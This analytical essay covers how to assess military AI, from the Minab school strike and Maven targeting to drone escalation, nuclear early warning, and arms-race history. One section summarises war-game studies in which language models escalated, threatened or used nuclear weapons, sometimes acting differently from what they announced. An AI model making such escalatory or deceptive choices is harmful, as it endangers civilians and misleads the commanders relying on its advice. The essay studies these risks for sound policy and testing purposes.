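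The best-supported cause of the Minab school strike is old information. The school shares a block with buildings used by Iran's Revolutionary Guards navy, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. Satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, but those from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, relaying CNN, reports that analysts could not update all their target information before the strikes began. According to The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note was missed and the military's systems did not share information properly.

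The role of AI is much less certain. Investigators examined whether AI models or other data tools were to blame. In March, Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026) summarised a Semafor report in which former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed people. In September, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in the Pentagon's review, who listed overreliance on AI as a contributing factor, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures and staff cuts. Erfan's newsletter is partisan, and its headline goes further than the findings.

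The Pentagon had not released its review at that point, although independent investigators had submitted findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that lawmakers had demanded the findings in July. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell whether Maven proposed the school as a target, ranked it highly, or only displayed a record people had made years before.

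The March and September accounts may both be right. If people left a school listed in the database as part of a naval base, software could pass it on as a target without malfunctioning, and an officer who checked the proposal against the same database would not find the error. Faster targeting would matter if it removed the hours in which somebody might have looked at a newer image. The staff cuts may also have mattered. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Hegseth had dramatically scaled back the Pentagon office meant to prevent such strikes.

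### The case for better tools

People misidentify targets even without AI. In 2009, Ray Ramos was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan that had been in a firefight for twenty hours. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gunners reported seeing enemy movement. He let them fire, and they wounded two Rangers. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos writes that software combining sensor data and flagging contradictions might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting machines make the decision.

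Crews sometimes overrule a machine that is right. In 1988, the combat system of the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. More automation bias might have saved the passengers by making the crew more likely to trust the system.

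Minab itself could support the case for AI. Software that compared recent satellite pictures with old target records might have detected the fence and the new entrance, and it could check thousands of sites in the time an analyst needs for a few. Proposing more targets is a different use of AI, and an army could buy software for either use without the other.

Accuracy figures for the software alone don't show how much good tools reduce civilian harm. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and human analysts 84 percent. Maven's figure fell below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. The software may have improved a great deal since then, but even in 2024 these figures could not show whether analysts did better with Maven than without it. Analysts might have exceeded 84 percent if Maven drew their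 attention to things they would have missed, or fallen below it if they trusted Maven too much.

### Comparing the team with and without the tool

An assessment should compare how officers perform with the tool and without it. Testers could give officers a set of cases with known answers, which half would work through with the tool and half without. The two groups would then swap conditions and work through a new set. Testers would count the wrong targets that officers approve and the valid ones they miss. The cases should include old records, enemy decoys and broken radio links. Officers should work at the pace and for the length of shift expected in a war.

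Speed can reverse the result, as in this invented example:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Targets approved per day | 50 | 500 |
| Share that are wrong | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong targets per day | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong targets per 500 approved | 10 | 5 |

The tool halves the error rate but leads to five times as many mistakes a day. If the army would eventually strike the same 500 targets anyway, the tool prevents five of the ten mistakes it would otherwise make. If the army strikes more targets because it can find them faster, the tool may increase the total harm. This depends on how commanders use the extra speed, so the assessor has to ask them how they plan to use it and later check their answers against what they did.

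A third version of the test, with the tool but at the old pace, would help show whether the software or the haste causes the errors. Commanders could then decide to spend some of the time saved on checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a case in which twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Some of those staff presumably spent part of their time checking, so a fair comparison would require finding out what the smaller team no longer does.

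The test would be demanding but feasible. Testers would need about 2,300 decisions with the tool and as many without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in errors from 2 percent to 1 percent. They would need more in practice, because decisions by the same officer are not independent. If the slower team made 50 decisions a day, it would take about 46 days to make 2,300. The test needs far fewer decisions than proving an error rate of one in a million would, because it only has to show which team does better.

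The officers taking part also need proper training. Hawley warns that undertrained crews undermine a trial's results, and that questionnaires are a poor substitute for measuring what crews do, because people using a new system often "don't know what they don't know".

The army should compare how officers perform with and without the tool before its use becomes routine. After several years, officers may do badly without it because they have lost practice, which would make the tool look better than it did when the army bought it. Keeping some teams in practice without the tool would preserve a fair baseline and leave the army with people who could carry on if an enemy jammed or corrupted the software.

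## Escalation between states and nuclear command

Comparing officers with and without an AI tool measures one army's mistakes but not how the opponent will respond, because the opponent isn't part of the test. Inadvertent escalation, the widening of a conflict that no side intended, depends on how each side reacts to the other and can happen even when every weapon works as designed.

### Two systems reacting to each other

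Suppose two neighbouring states patrol a disputed border with drones, and each uses software to decide how many to send. State A's software sends *a* drones for every drone it detects from State B, and State B's software sends *b* for every drone it detects from State A. Each full exchange multiplies the number of drones by *a* times *b*. The incident grows if this product is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

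State A's engineers set *a* at 1.1 so that their side always has a slight advantage. They test the software against a simulated opponent that sends 0.8 drones for every one it sees. The product *ab* is 0.88, so an incident that begins with ten drones shrinks to about three after ten exchanges. But State B's engineers have also set *b* at 1.1. When the two real systems meet, the product is 1.21, and ten exchanges turn ten drones into 67. Neither program has a fault, and State A couldn't have found the problem by testing its own software, because State B keeps the value of *b* secret.

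Two booksellers on Amazon produced the same effect in 2011. One seller used a program that priced a biology book slightly below the other seller's copy, and the other used a program that priced it about 27 percent above the first seller's. The price passed $23 million before anyone stepped in.

Speed determines whether people can step in before a border incident gets that far. Officials have more than a week to notice the pattern and telephone the other side if each exchange of drones takes a day, but only ten minutes if it takes a minute. Requiring an officer to approve each launch would slow the exchange, but it wouldn't stop the incident from growing if officers on both sides approved nearly everything their software proposed.

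Working alone, State A's assessors can still run the simulation with many values of *b* and report which ones make the incident grow. If they lower *a* to 0.8, it will grow only if *b* is above 1.25. They can also make the software stop and wait for a senior decision after three exchanges. Lowering *a* and pausing both carry a military risk, since State B could exploit an opponent that it knows will always send fewer drones or pause.

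### Less time to decide and fewer forces that survive

A long-range missile takes about thirty minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast could arrive in half that time or less. After sensors detect a launch, staff must assess the warning and brief the leader, and an order needs time to reach the missile crews, so the leader may have less than ten minutes to decide.

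A leader who expects to lose missiles on the ground may launch them "on warning", before the attacker's weapons arrive. Lin explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Texas National Security Review, 2025) that if the warning is false, this launch starts a nuclear war by mistake. Munitions that hunt radars increase the pressure to launch early, because a state that lost its warning radars might detect an incoming missile only a few minutes before impact.

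Submarines normally reduce this pressure because they are hard to find, so their owner can wait out an attack and still retaliate. Lin warns that an opponent might locate them by combining AI with advanced sensors, which would make a disarming first strike more tempting.

Suppose a state keeps four missile submarines at sea, and an opponent has the same independent chance of locating each one. If that chance is 10 percent, the opponent has a 0.01 percent chance of locating all four. At 50 percent, the chance of locating all four rises to 6 percent, and at 90 percent it rises to 66 percent. In practice, a method that locates one submarine will probably also work on others of the same design, so the owner should worry well before the chance of locating each one reaches 90 percent.

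The owner can only guess this chance from what it knows of the opponent's research. An opponent that had made no progress would find that hard to prove. The owner might therefore build more missiles, or prepare to fire them sooner, in response to a capability that doesn't exist.

Lin also describes an AI system authorized to make non-nuclear attacks on satellites that guide conventional weapons. If those satellites also serve the opponent's nuclear forces, the opponent may see the attack as preparation for a nuclear strike. Nuclear war is much more likely to grow out of a conventional conflict than to begin with a surprise attack, so this route to nuclear war deserves at least as much attention as AI in nuclear command. A review limited to nuclear command networks would miss the anti-satellite system because it is not part of one.

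### More states and armed groups

Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make, whereas a trained classifier is a computer file that anyone who obtains it can copy at almost no cost. Several other parts of the example munition, including a small aircraft, a camera and a radio, are sold on the civilian market. A reliable warhead and resistance to jamming are harder to obtain, so copies will often be worse than the original. Their lower quality may protect soldiers with good defences but not the lorry drivers, because a cheap copy may lack the timer, the radio link or the classifier's latest corrections.

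Assessing how states would react to each other becomes harder as more of them buy automated systems. Among *n* states there are *n*(*n*−1)/2 pairs, so three states with automated border patrols form three pairs and twenty form 190. The states in most of these pairs will never confront each other, but a state that has carefully studied its main rival may know almost nothing about how its software would interact with a third country's.

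Armed groups already adapt civilian technology. The Islamic State group dropped grenades from hobby drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. A group with autonomous munitions could do more damage and hide its role. If it destroyed a nuclear-armed state's radar with a copied munition, that state's officials might blame the country that designed the weapon.

Strategists use the term "catalytic" for a nuclear war that a third party sets off between two other states. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* (Johnson, 2021) connects this old worry with AI. A state attacked in this way would have to identify the attacker while working out whether more attacks were coming. A weapon's designers could help by making copies traceable, but the usual safety process doesn't require them to consider what happens after someone steals the design.

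### War games with language models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) simulated how states might react to each other by having a language model run eight invented nations for fourteen turns. On each turn, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The study ran each of five models ten times in each of three starting situations (a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 simulations.

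Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack. All five models escalated early in the simulations, and none showed statistically significant de-escalation over the fourteen turns. In the neutral situation, GPT-3.5's average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes made up 0.1 to 0.2 percent of the actions chosen by GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 percent of those chosen by GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

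Rivera and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept, and all five models are now obsolete. The GPT-4-Base result still matters as the technology spreads, because users can remove a model's safety training or choose a model that never had much.

Elbaum and Panter argued in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) that such findings had caused too much alarm. They repeated the neutral version of the game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and made changes that any staff officer could make. Asking the model to write down de-escalation strategies before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and eliminated nuclear strikes. Nearly eliminating the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 percent.

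These interventions had large effects for little work, and an army that uses such models should try them. But the simulated nations still escalated somewhat, and the experiment tested only one model, with ten runs per setting. It also didn't measure whether the calmer nations achieved their aims, so it can't show whether a commander would keep the calming instruction during a war.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested three newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The models took the roles of two rival nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union in the early Cold War. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match what they had announced. The thirty or so options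 ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, meaning one on the enemy's homeland. The table shows how often each model crossed a threshold in the fourteen times it played a side.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Strategic nuclear threat | All-out nuclear war |
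|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 | 5 | 2 |

No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 percent of nuclear moves. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. A test with only open-ended crises would have made it look far more restrained than it was.

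The game's rules explain part of this violence. Whichever side chose the more escalatory action gained territory, so restraint usually meant losing territory, and making a concession was even worse. To represent accidents, the game also randomly replaced some nuclear moves with more extreme ones. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars happened this way, after it had chosen a lesser action, while Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings.

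A much larger experiment in August 2026, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), used questions instead of games. It included 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, with variations in the country the model was advising and some of the wording. Eight models answered every version five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

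These figures are percentages of choices, while the 95 percent in Payne's experiment is a percentage of games. Payne's games averaged about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If every choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, 47 percent of games would include at least one strike. Repeated choices can therefore explain a good part of the gap. The rest probably comes from the different models and scenarios, the deadlines, and rules that rewarded escalation.

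The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed in only 43 percent of cases, and in 24 percent of cases a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the next answer might be different. Models chose a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues avoid calling this bias, since real states also have different nuclear doctrines.

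The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear weapon in a simulation. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in a game in which launching a nuclear weapon guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. When the player was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and never in Japanese. In a further test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English cut launches from 93 percent to 37 percent. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. The game rewarded launching and never mentioned civilians, so its launch rates are weak evidence of how models would act in a real crisis, but they show that the results of a safety test in one language may not hold in another.

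The main objection to all these experiments is that they don't predict real use. Nobody can convert the share of games in which models escalated into a probability of war. Real leaders have advisers, allies and private channels to the enemy, and they know that people will die. The experiments had no human players for comparison, although both Payne and Jensen et al. cite an earlier war game in which models were more aggressive than national-security experts. Newer models have replaced the ones tested, and a defence ministry would add its own instructions, documents and safeguards.

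But the same objection applies to reassuring results. A model that never launches in a game might still give dangerous advice in a crisis its testers didn't imagine. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method yet exists to verify that a model won't make catastrophically escalatory decisions. The experiments are most useful for finding weaknesses, such as sensitivity to deadlines or unstable answers. Testers should then look for these weaknesses in the system an army plans to use.

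### AI in nuclear command

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Lin finds no serious proposal to let a computer make the launch decision. The difficult cases are the systems that inform the decision.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes the American nuclear command network (NC3) as having more than 200 components, some of which already use simpler forms of AI, for example in early-warning sensors. AI tools that help commanders make decisions may follow. In 2024, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said the command was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernising NC3. In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi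 (2026) describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated and suggests that AI could improve how they process, verify and present information.

Lin wrote in 2025 that nobody outside government knew how any particular country used AI for specific tasks in nuclear command. Plausible uses include predicting when parts will fail, planning a cruise missile's route before a war, combining data from many sensors and suggesting options to commanders. Predicting part failures would worry few people, but combining sensor data and suggesting options could shape what a leader believes about an attack.

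A promise of human control may not prevent escalation. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that begins with satellites and radars and ends with a confident recommendation to the national leader. The leader decides, so the state has kept its promise. But the leader has little time and no other information, and is as prone to automation bias as anyone else.

Some states may also see an advantage in giving up control, because a threat to retaliate is easier to believe if it doesn't depend on a frightened leader carrying it out. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter to get launch orders to its missiles even if a first strike had killed its leaders. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. If they are right, the loss of human control that makes automation dangerous in a false alarm also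 makes it attractive as a threat, and an assessment that considers only technical faults will miss why a government wants it.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live computer at the American warning centre, and its screens showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked with the satellite and radar operators, who had seen no missiles. In June 1980, a faulty chip made American screens show incoming missiles in numbers that kept changing. Bomber crews started their engines before staff confirmed that the sensors had detected nothing.

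On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he doubted that the United States would begin a nuclear war with so few. The system had apparently registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

In all three cases, people had evidence or knowledge that did not come from the system that raised the alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the 1979 tape for a real attack, because a realistic exercise contains the data that a real attack would produce. But software connected directly to the radars might have noticed the contradiction, while software connected to the computer running the tape would not have.

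### Why most alerts would still be false

A nuclear attack is so unlikely in any given hour that even a very good warning system will mostly raise false alarms. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way in a particular hour, *d* the probability that the system detects a real attack, and *f* the probability that it raises an alarm when there is none. The probability that an alert is genuine is:

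*dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1−*p*))

Suppose *p* is one in a million, *d* is 99 percent and *f* is one in 10,000. In a million hours, the system would produce about one genuine alert and 100 false ones, so about 1 percent of its alerts would be genuine. It would raise a false alarm roughly every fourteen months.

| Situation | Chance of attack in an hour | False-alarm rate per hour | Chance that an alert is genuine |
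|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
| Ten times fewer false alarms | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| A hundred times fewer | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50% |
| Severe crisis | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 91% |

Even if engineers cut false alarms tenfold, about ten in every eleven alerts would still be false. The improvement would also be difficult to prove, because under the rule used for weapon trials, engineers would need about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a false alarm to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was below one per 100,000 hours. They could replay old sensor data much faster, but those recordings wouldn't include every future fault. Missile tests and space launches help engineers check whether the sensors detect rockets, but no country has recordings of a large nuclear attack that they could use to test the system.

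The last row of the table shows why crises are dangerous. The warning system is as good as in the first row, but leaders who think an attack is a thousand times more likely should believe the alert. A more accurate sensor can't correct a mistaken belief about the other side's intentions. If leaders have misread those intentions and the true chance is still one in a million, they will be about 91 percent sure of an attack when the right figure is 1 percent.

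A second, independent sensor helps much more than a modest improvement to the first. If two systems each have the detection and false-alarm rates in the first row, and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm in the same hour only once in 100 million hours. Even in ordinary times, about 99 percent of alerts from both systems would be genuine. But if one in every hundred false alarms affects both systems at once, that share drops to about 50 percent.

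AI software that merges satellite and radar data into one confident answer may remove the independence that makes the second sensor valuable. A safer design would let the software compare the two sets of data while staff kept separate access to each. Assessors should measure how often both sensors fail together, because they can learn little about this from each sensor's individual failure rate.

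### When better warning makes war less likely

Used well, AI could still make nuclear forces safer. It could examine more satellite, radar and intelligence data than people can, and find contradictions sooner. Reducing false alarms from one every fourteen months to one every eleven years would spare leaders many dangerous moments, even though most remaining alerts would still be false. The Federation of American Scientists adds that faster processing could give decision-makers more time.

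Software that assesses alerts faster reduces the risk of escalation only if leaders use the time saved to check the warning. Suppose it cuts the time needed to assess an alert from six minutes to two. The leader could spend the other four waiting for data from a second radar or calling the opposing government. But military planners might treat the faster assessment as a reason to launch four minutes earlier, and the leader would be no better informed than before.

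Leaders can risk waiting only if they expect enough of their forces to survive an attack. A state with well-hidden submarines can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real, but a state that expects to lose all its forces on the ground will feel pressure to act even on a warning it knows may be false. Lin notes that removing vulnerable missiles, such as those in fixed silos, would reduce the danger from false warnings, though he takes no position on whether to remove them. Better warning is therefore most stabilising for states whose forces are already fairly secure. The AI and sensor research that improves warning could also help an opponent find those forces, which would reduce the benefit.

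### Proposals for assessing nuclear command

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a common framework for assessing AI in American nuclear systems. The first set of tests would measure how often a model invents false information with realistic data and operating conditions. The second would observe operators using the software, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure. In the third, teams would attack the system, for example by corrupting its training data or feeding it misleading inputs.

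Five defence and energy bodies would write the framework, including Strategic Command and the agency that looks after American warheads. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. The AI office and the research agency DARPA would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which coordinates decisions on warheads and their delivery systems. This would involve people who understand AI before the main choices were final.

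This would fill a gap. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 already sets a policy that AI must not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. But a system could comply with that principle and still mislead the president. Tests of tired operators would show some of this danger. However, the proposal sets no pass mark and describes no test of how another country would react to the system.

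Lin offers a way to sort uses by risk before detailed testing begins. A use is less risky if it meets at least one of six conditions. The table applies these conditions to two possible uses.

| Condition | Predicting missile maintenance | Combining early-warning data |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have small consequences | Usually | No |
| Civilian companies do something similar | Yes | Only in part |
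| People have time to review the output | Yes | Minutes at most |
| Testers can check the output against the facts | Yes | For false alarms, but not for a large attack |
| The rest of the system works without it | Yes | Only if staff keep separate displays |
| Something can limit the worst result | Yes | Only before a launch |

Lin's conditions give officials a quick and sensible reason to begin with maintenance. Lin warns that the conditions can't be placed on a single scale, but also suggests that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets. Officials should be careful with that suggestion, because a warning tool could have civilian equivalents, separate displays and good test data but still leave the leader no time to question it. Meeting the other conditions would not make up for that lack of time.

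Another option is a numerical limit on the probability of accidental launch. American weapon designers already work to such limits for the warhead. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion must be below one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and below one in a million in an accident such as a fire. A limit for nuclear command would have to cover sensors, software, staff and leaders as well.

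An assessor could estimate the risk of a mistaken launch by multiplying the yearly number of serious false alarms by the probability of each later step. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has one serious false alarm a year, that one in 100 of these alarms reaches the leader as a probable attack, and that the leader would order a launch in one of every 1,000 such cases. The chance of a mistaken launch would then be one in 100,000 a year. If all nine nuclear-armed states had the same risk, the chance of at least one mistaken launch over fifty years would be about 0.45 percent.

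Suppose AI cuts false alarms tenfold, but staff trust the new system so much that they pass one alarm in ten to the leader instead of one in 100. The overall risk hasn't changed. A programme that reported only the drop in false alarms would appear to have made the country ten times safer.

The last number in the chain is the weakest, since no experiment can show how often a president would order a launch by mistake. A government could manipulate the result by choosing a convenient figure. The calculation is still worth making, because officials have to state their assumptions and can see which ones affect the result most. The limit covers only accidental launches, so a state could meet it and still end up in a nuclear war through escalation. For example, two states' systems could draw them into a conventional war in which a leader deliberately orders a nuclear strike.

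The United States has also reviewed its safeguards. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, began campaigning for a "failsafe" review in early 2020. NTI's *Failsafe Factsheet* (2022) describes the aim as finding ways to strengthen protection against unauthorised, inadvertent or mistaken use of a nuclear weapon, including after a false warning. It also calls for the review to be independent, which matters because the officials who run a warning system have reasons to believe it works.

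Congress ordered a review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapon systems in Section 1644 of its defence legislation for 2022. A federal advisory committee on nuclear failsafe and risk reduction has since completed a final report, which NTI's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* lists for download. The report's completion doesn't show that the safeguards have improved. Judging that requires knowing which recommendations the Pentagon has carried out and whether they work in exercises, and much of this evidence is likely to be secret.

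NTI has challenged the other nuclear powers to conduct their own reviews. The United States has a direct interest in these reviews because a false alarm in a Russian or Chinese warning centre could lead to a missile strike on American cities, however well American systems work.

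## What happens to weapons programmes when assessment is cut

A government that fears falling behind a rival may cut independent reviews of warning systems and munitions because they take time and skilled staff. An unreviewed weapon may still work if its designers guessed right, but if they made mistakes, people discover them later, when they cost more to fix and there are fewer alternatives.

### From an early order to a fixed doctrine

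Suppose an army orders 5,000 of the example munitions before anyone has listed the hazards. The contract sets the weight and price and specifies an ordinary daylight camera. A few dozen trials near dusk would have shown that the classifier mistakes lorries for armoured vehicles in low sun. Without those trials, crews discover the fault only after the munitions have burnt lorries, if at all.

Fixing a problem costs more after a weapon is built than at the design stage. To take invented figures, suppose a thermal camera would solve a problem in an order of 5,000 munitions. Including it in the design would add $2,000 to each munition, or $10 million in total. Fitting it to finished munitions might require a new nose, a bigger battery and fresh flight trials. At $8,000 per munition, that would come to $40 million. Retrofitting costs more because engineers have to undo work as well as add to it.

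The army also lacks the data the trials would have produced. If nobody recorded how often the old version made mistakes in each lighting condition, engineers can't show that the new camera helps, and lawyers can't tell commanders when they may launch.

Meanwhile, the army comes to depend on the weapon. It retires some anti-tank guns, retrains their crews and writes war plans that rely on 5,000 munitions. Withdrawing the munitions for repair would now leave it with too few weapons to face tanks. An official who would have rejected the error rate before the contract may accept it to avoid that shortage. Even known faults can remain uncorrected when a weapon is used in combat, as happened with the Patriot batteries in 2003.

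### Multiple-warhead missiles

A weapon can pass its engineering tests and still leave its owner less secure. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) let one missile carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, uses American archives to trace how the United States came to deploy them. In 1968 the country stopped adding land-based long-range missiles, at 1,054, and began testing MIRVs as a cheap way to increase its firepower. The first entered service in 1970.

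Putting several independently targeted warheads on each missile (MIRVs) gives an advantage to whichever side strikes first. Suppose two states each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and one warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker would have to fire all 1,000 missiles to destroy about 600, and would have none left against the defender's remaining 400. With three warheads per missile, the attacker could do the same damage with 334 missiles and keep 666. Each side then has a reason to fire early in a crisis, because it may lose most of its missiles if it waits.

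American officials discussed this danger before deployment. In mid-1969 Gerard Smith, the head of the government's arms control agency, argued for a ban, warning that leaving some weapons out of an agreement would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". His agency predicted that the largest Soviet missile could carry eight warheads by 1978. But President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wanted to regain nuclear superiority without paying for a much larger arsenal, and expected to keep their lead in technology.

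In the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States proposed a ban on MIRVs with inspections on Soviet territory, while the Soviet Union proposed one that would have allowed testing. Neither accepted the other's terms. The agreement of May 1972 limited the number of missiles but not the number of warheads. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a chapter of its official history, gives the limits for land-based missiles as 1,054 for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union. The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) list, among the criticisms to expect, that the Soviet Union could catch up in MIRVs while the United States could not catch up in missile numbers.

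The Soviet Union began deploying MIRVs in 1974 and, according to Kieninger, added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. That December, Kissinger told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) describes this remark as the closest he came to second-guessing his record on arms control. Time's *The Detente Dilemma*, a participant's account, says the Soviet force later passed 1,000 MIRVed missiles, a number American officials had thought intolerable in 1974.

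By then, American doctrine depended on the land-based Minuteman missiles, which Soviet MIRVs threatened. Pentagon planners wanted the option of striking Soviet silos without attacking cities, and Minuteman was their fastest and most accurate weapon for this. According to the official history, its survival was essential to both war planning and the next round of talks.

Officials disagreed about how much danger this created. The defence secretary's staff feared a surprise attack on Minuteman, but the Air Force thought the threat "grossly overdrawn", and analysts at the National Security Council pointed out that American submarines could still retaliate. The archives show that the warning reached the White House, that the agreement left MIRVs unlimited, and that the Soviet Union then built them. An early ban on flight tests would plausibly have stopped this, but no document can prove it. Soviet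 engineers might have developed MIRVs anyway, though their generals would have hesitated to rely on a weapon that had never flown.

MIRVs are therefore a case of neglected strategic assessment. Engineers had tested the weapon, but the people who approved it gave too little weight to what the other side would do once it had MIRVs too.

### Missile defence before the tests were complete

The American ground-based missile defence had the more familiar problem of too little testing. Its interceptors are meant to collide in space with warheads from a state such as North Korea. In 1998 an expert panel led by Larry Welch, a retired general, said that hurried testing of this kind of interceptor had become a "rush to failure". In August 2000 Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's operational test director, reported that the trials had been too limited to support a decision to deploy. President Clinton postponed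 the decision the following month.

In January 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, the Bush administration's defence secretary, exempted the programme from the usual process for setting military requirements. By 11 December 2002, interceptors had hit their targets in five of eight tests. The test that day failed because the part designed to hit the warhead did not separate from its rocket. Six days later, President Bush announced that the system would begin operating in 2004.

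There was a serious argument for fielding the American missile defence system before it was fully tested. North Korea had sent a missile over Japan in 1998, and a poor defence might still stop one warhead. Officials also planned to improve the system after installing it. But in April 2004 the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, warned that no component had yet been flight-tested in the form the Pentagon would field. The first interceptor went into its silo in Alaska that July.

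In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors did not launch. A software fault stopped the first, and a support arm in the silo stopped the second. The deployed version did not hit a target until September 2006.

The Pentagon then repeated the pattern with an improved version of the interceptor, which it began installing in 2008, before any had hit a target. The new interceptors missed in both tests in 2010, and investigators traced the second miss to vibration that upset the guidance system. Ten of the thirty interceptors in silos were of this type. Congress's auditors reported in 2012 that the cost of showing that they worked had risen from $236 million to about $1 billion. They first succeeded in a test in June 2014.

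By the end of 2013 the system had hit its target in eight of sixteen tests. Even if the tests had all been alike, that record would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 25 to 75 percent. A commander deciding how many interceptors to fire at each incoming warhead needs a narrower estimate. If each interceptor has an independent chance *p* of hitting, four of them stop the warhead with probability 1−(1−*p*)^4, which is about 68 percent when *p* is 25 percent and 99.6 percent when *p* is 75 percent.

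| Success rate per interceptor | Chance that four stop one warhead |
|---|---|
| 25% | 68% |
| 50% | 94% |
| 75% | 99.6% |

Four interceptors with the same guidance flaw could all miss. The missing tests therefore left engineers with faults to fix and commanders unsure how much protection they had.

The repair bill and the failures after fielding are documented, and more flight tests before production would probably have exposed some of the faults sooner. The effect on American security is harder to judge, because nobody has fired a nuclear missile at the United States. There was time to test, since North Korea did not successfully fly a missile able to reach the American mainland until 2017, but officials in 2002 could not have known that.

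In 2002, the United States withdrew from its treaty limiting missile defences so that it could build the system. In 2018, President Putin presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-armed underwater drone, as an answer to American missile defence. The defence may have been one reason for building them, but it was also a convenient justification.

### The Pentagon's case for speed in 2026

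On 9 January 2026, Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo that calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memo doesn't define alignment or estimate either risk.

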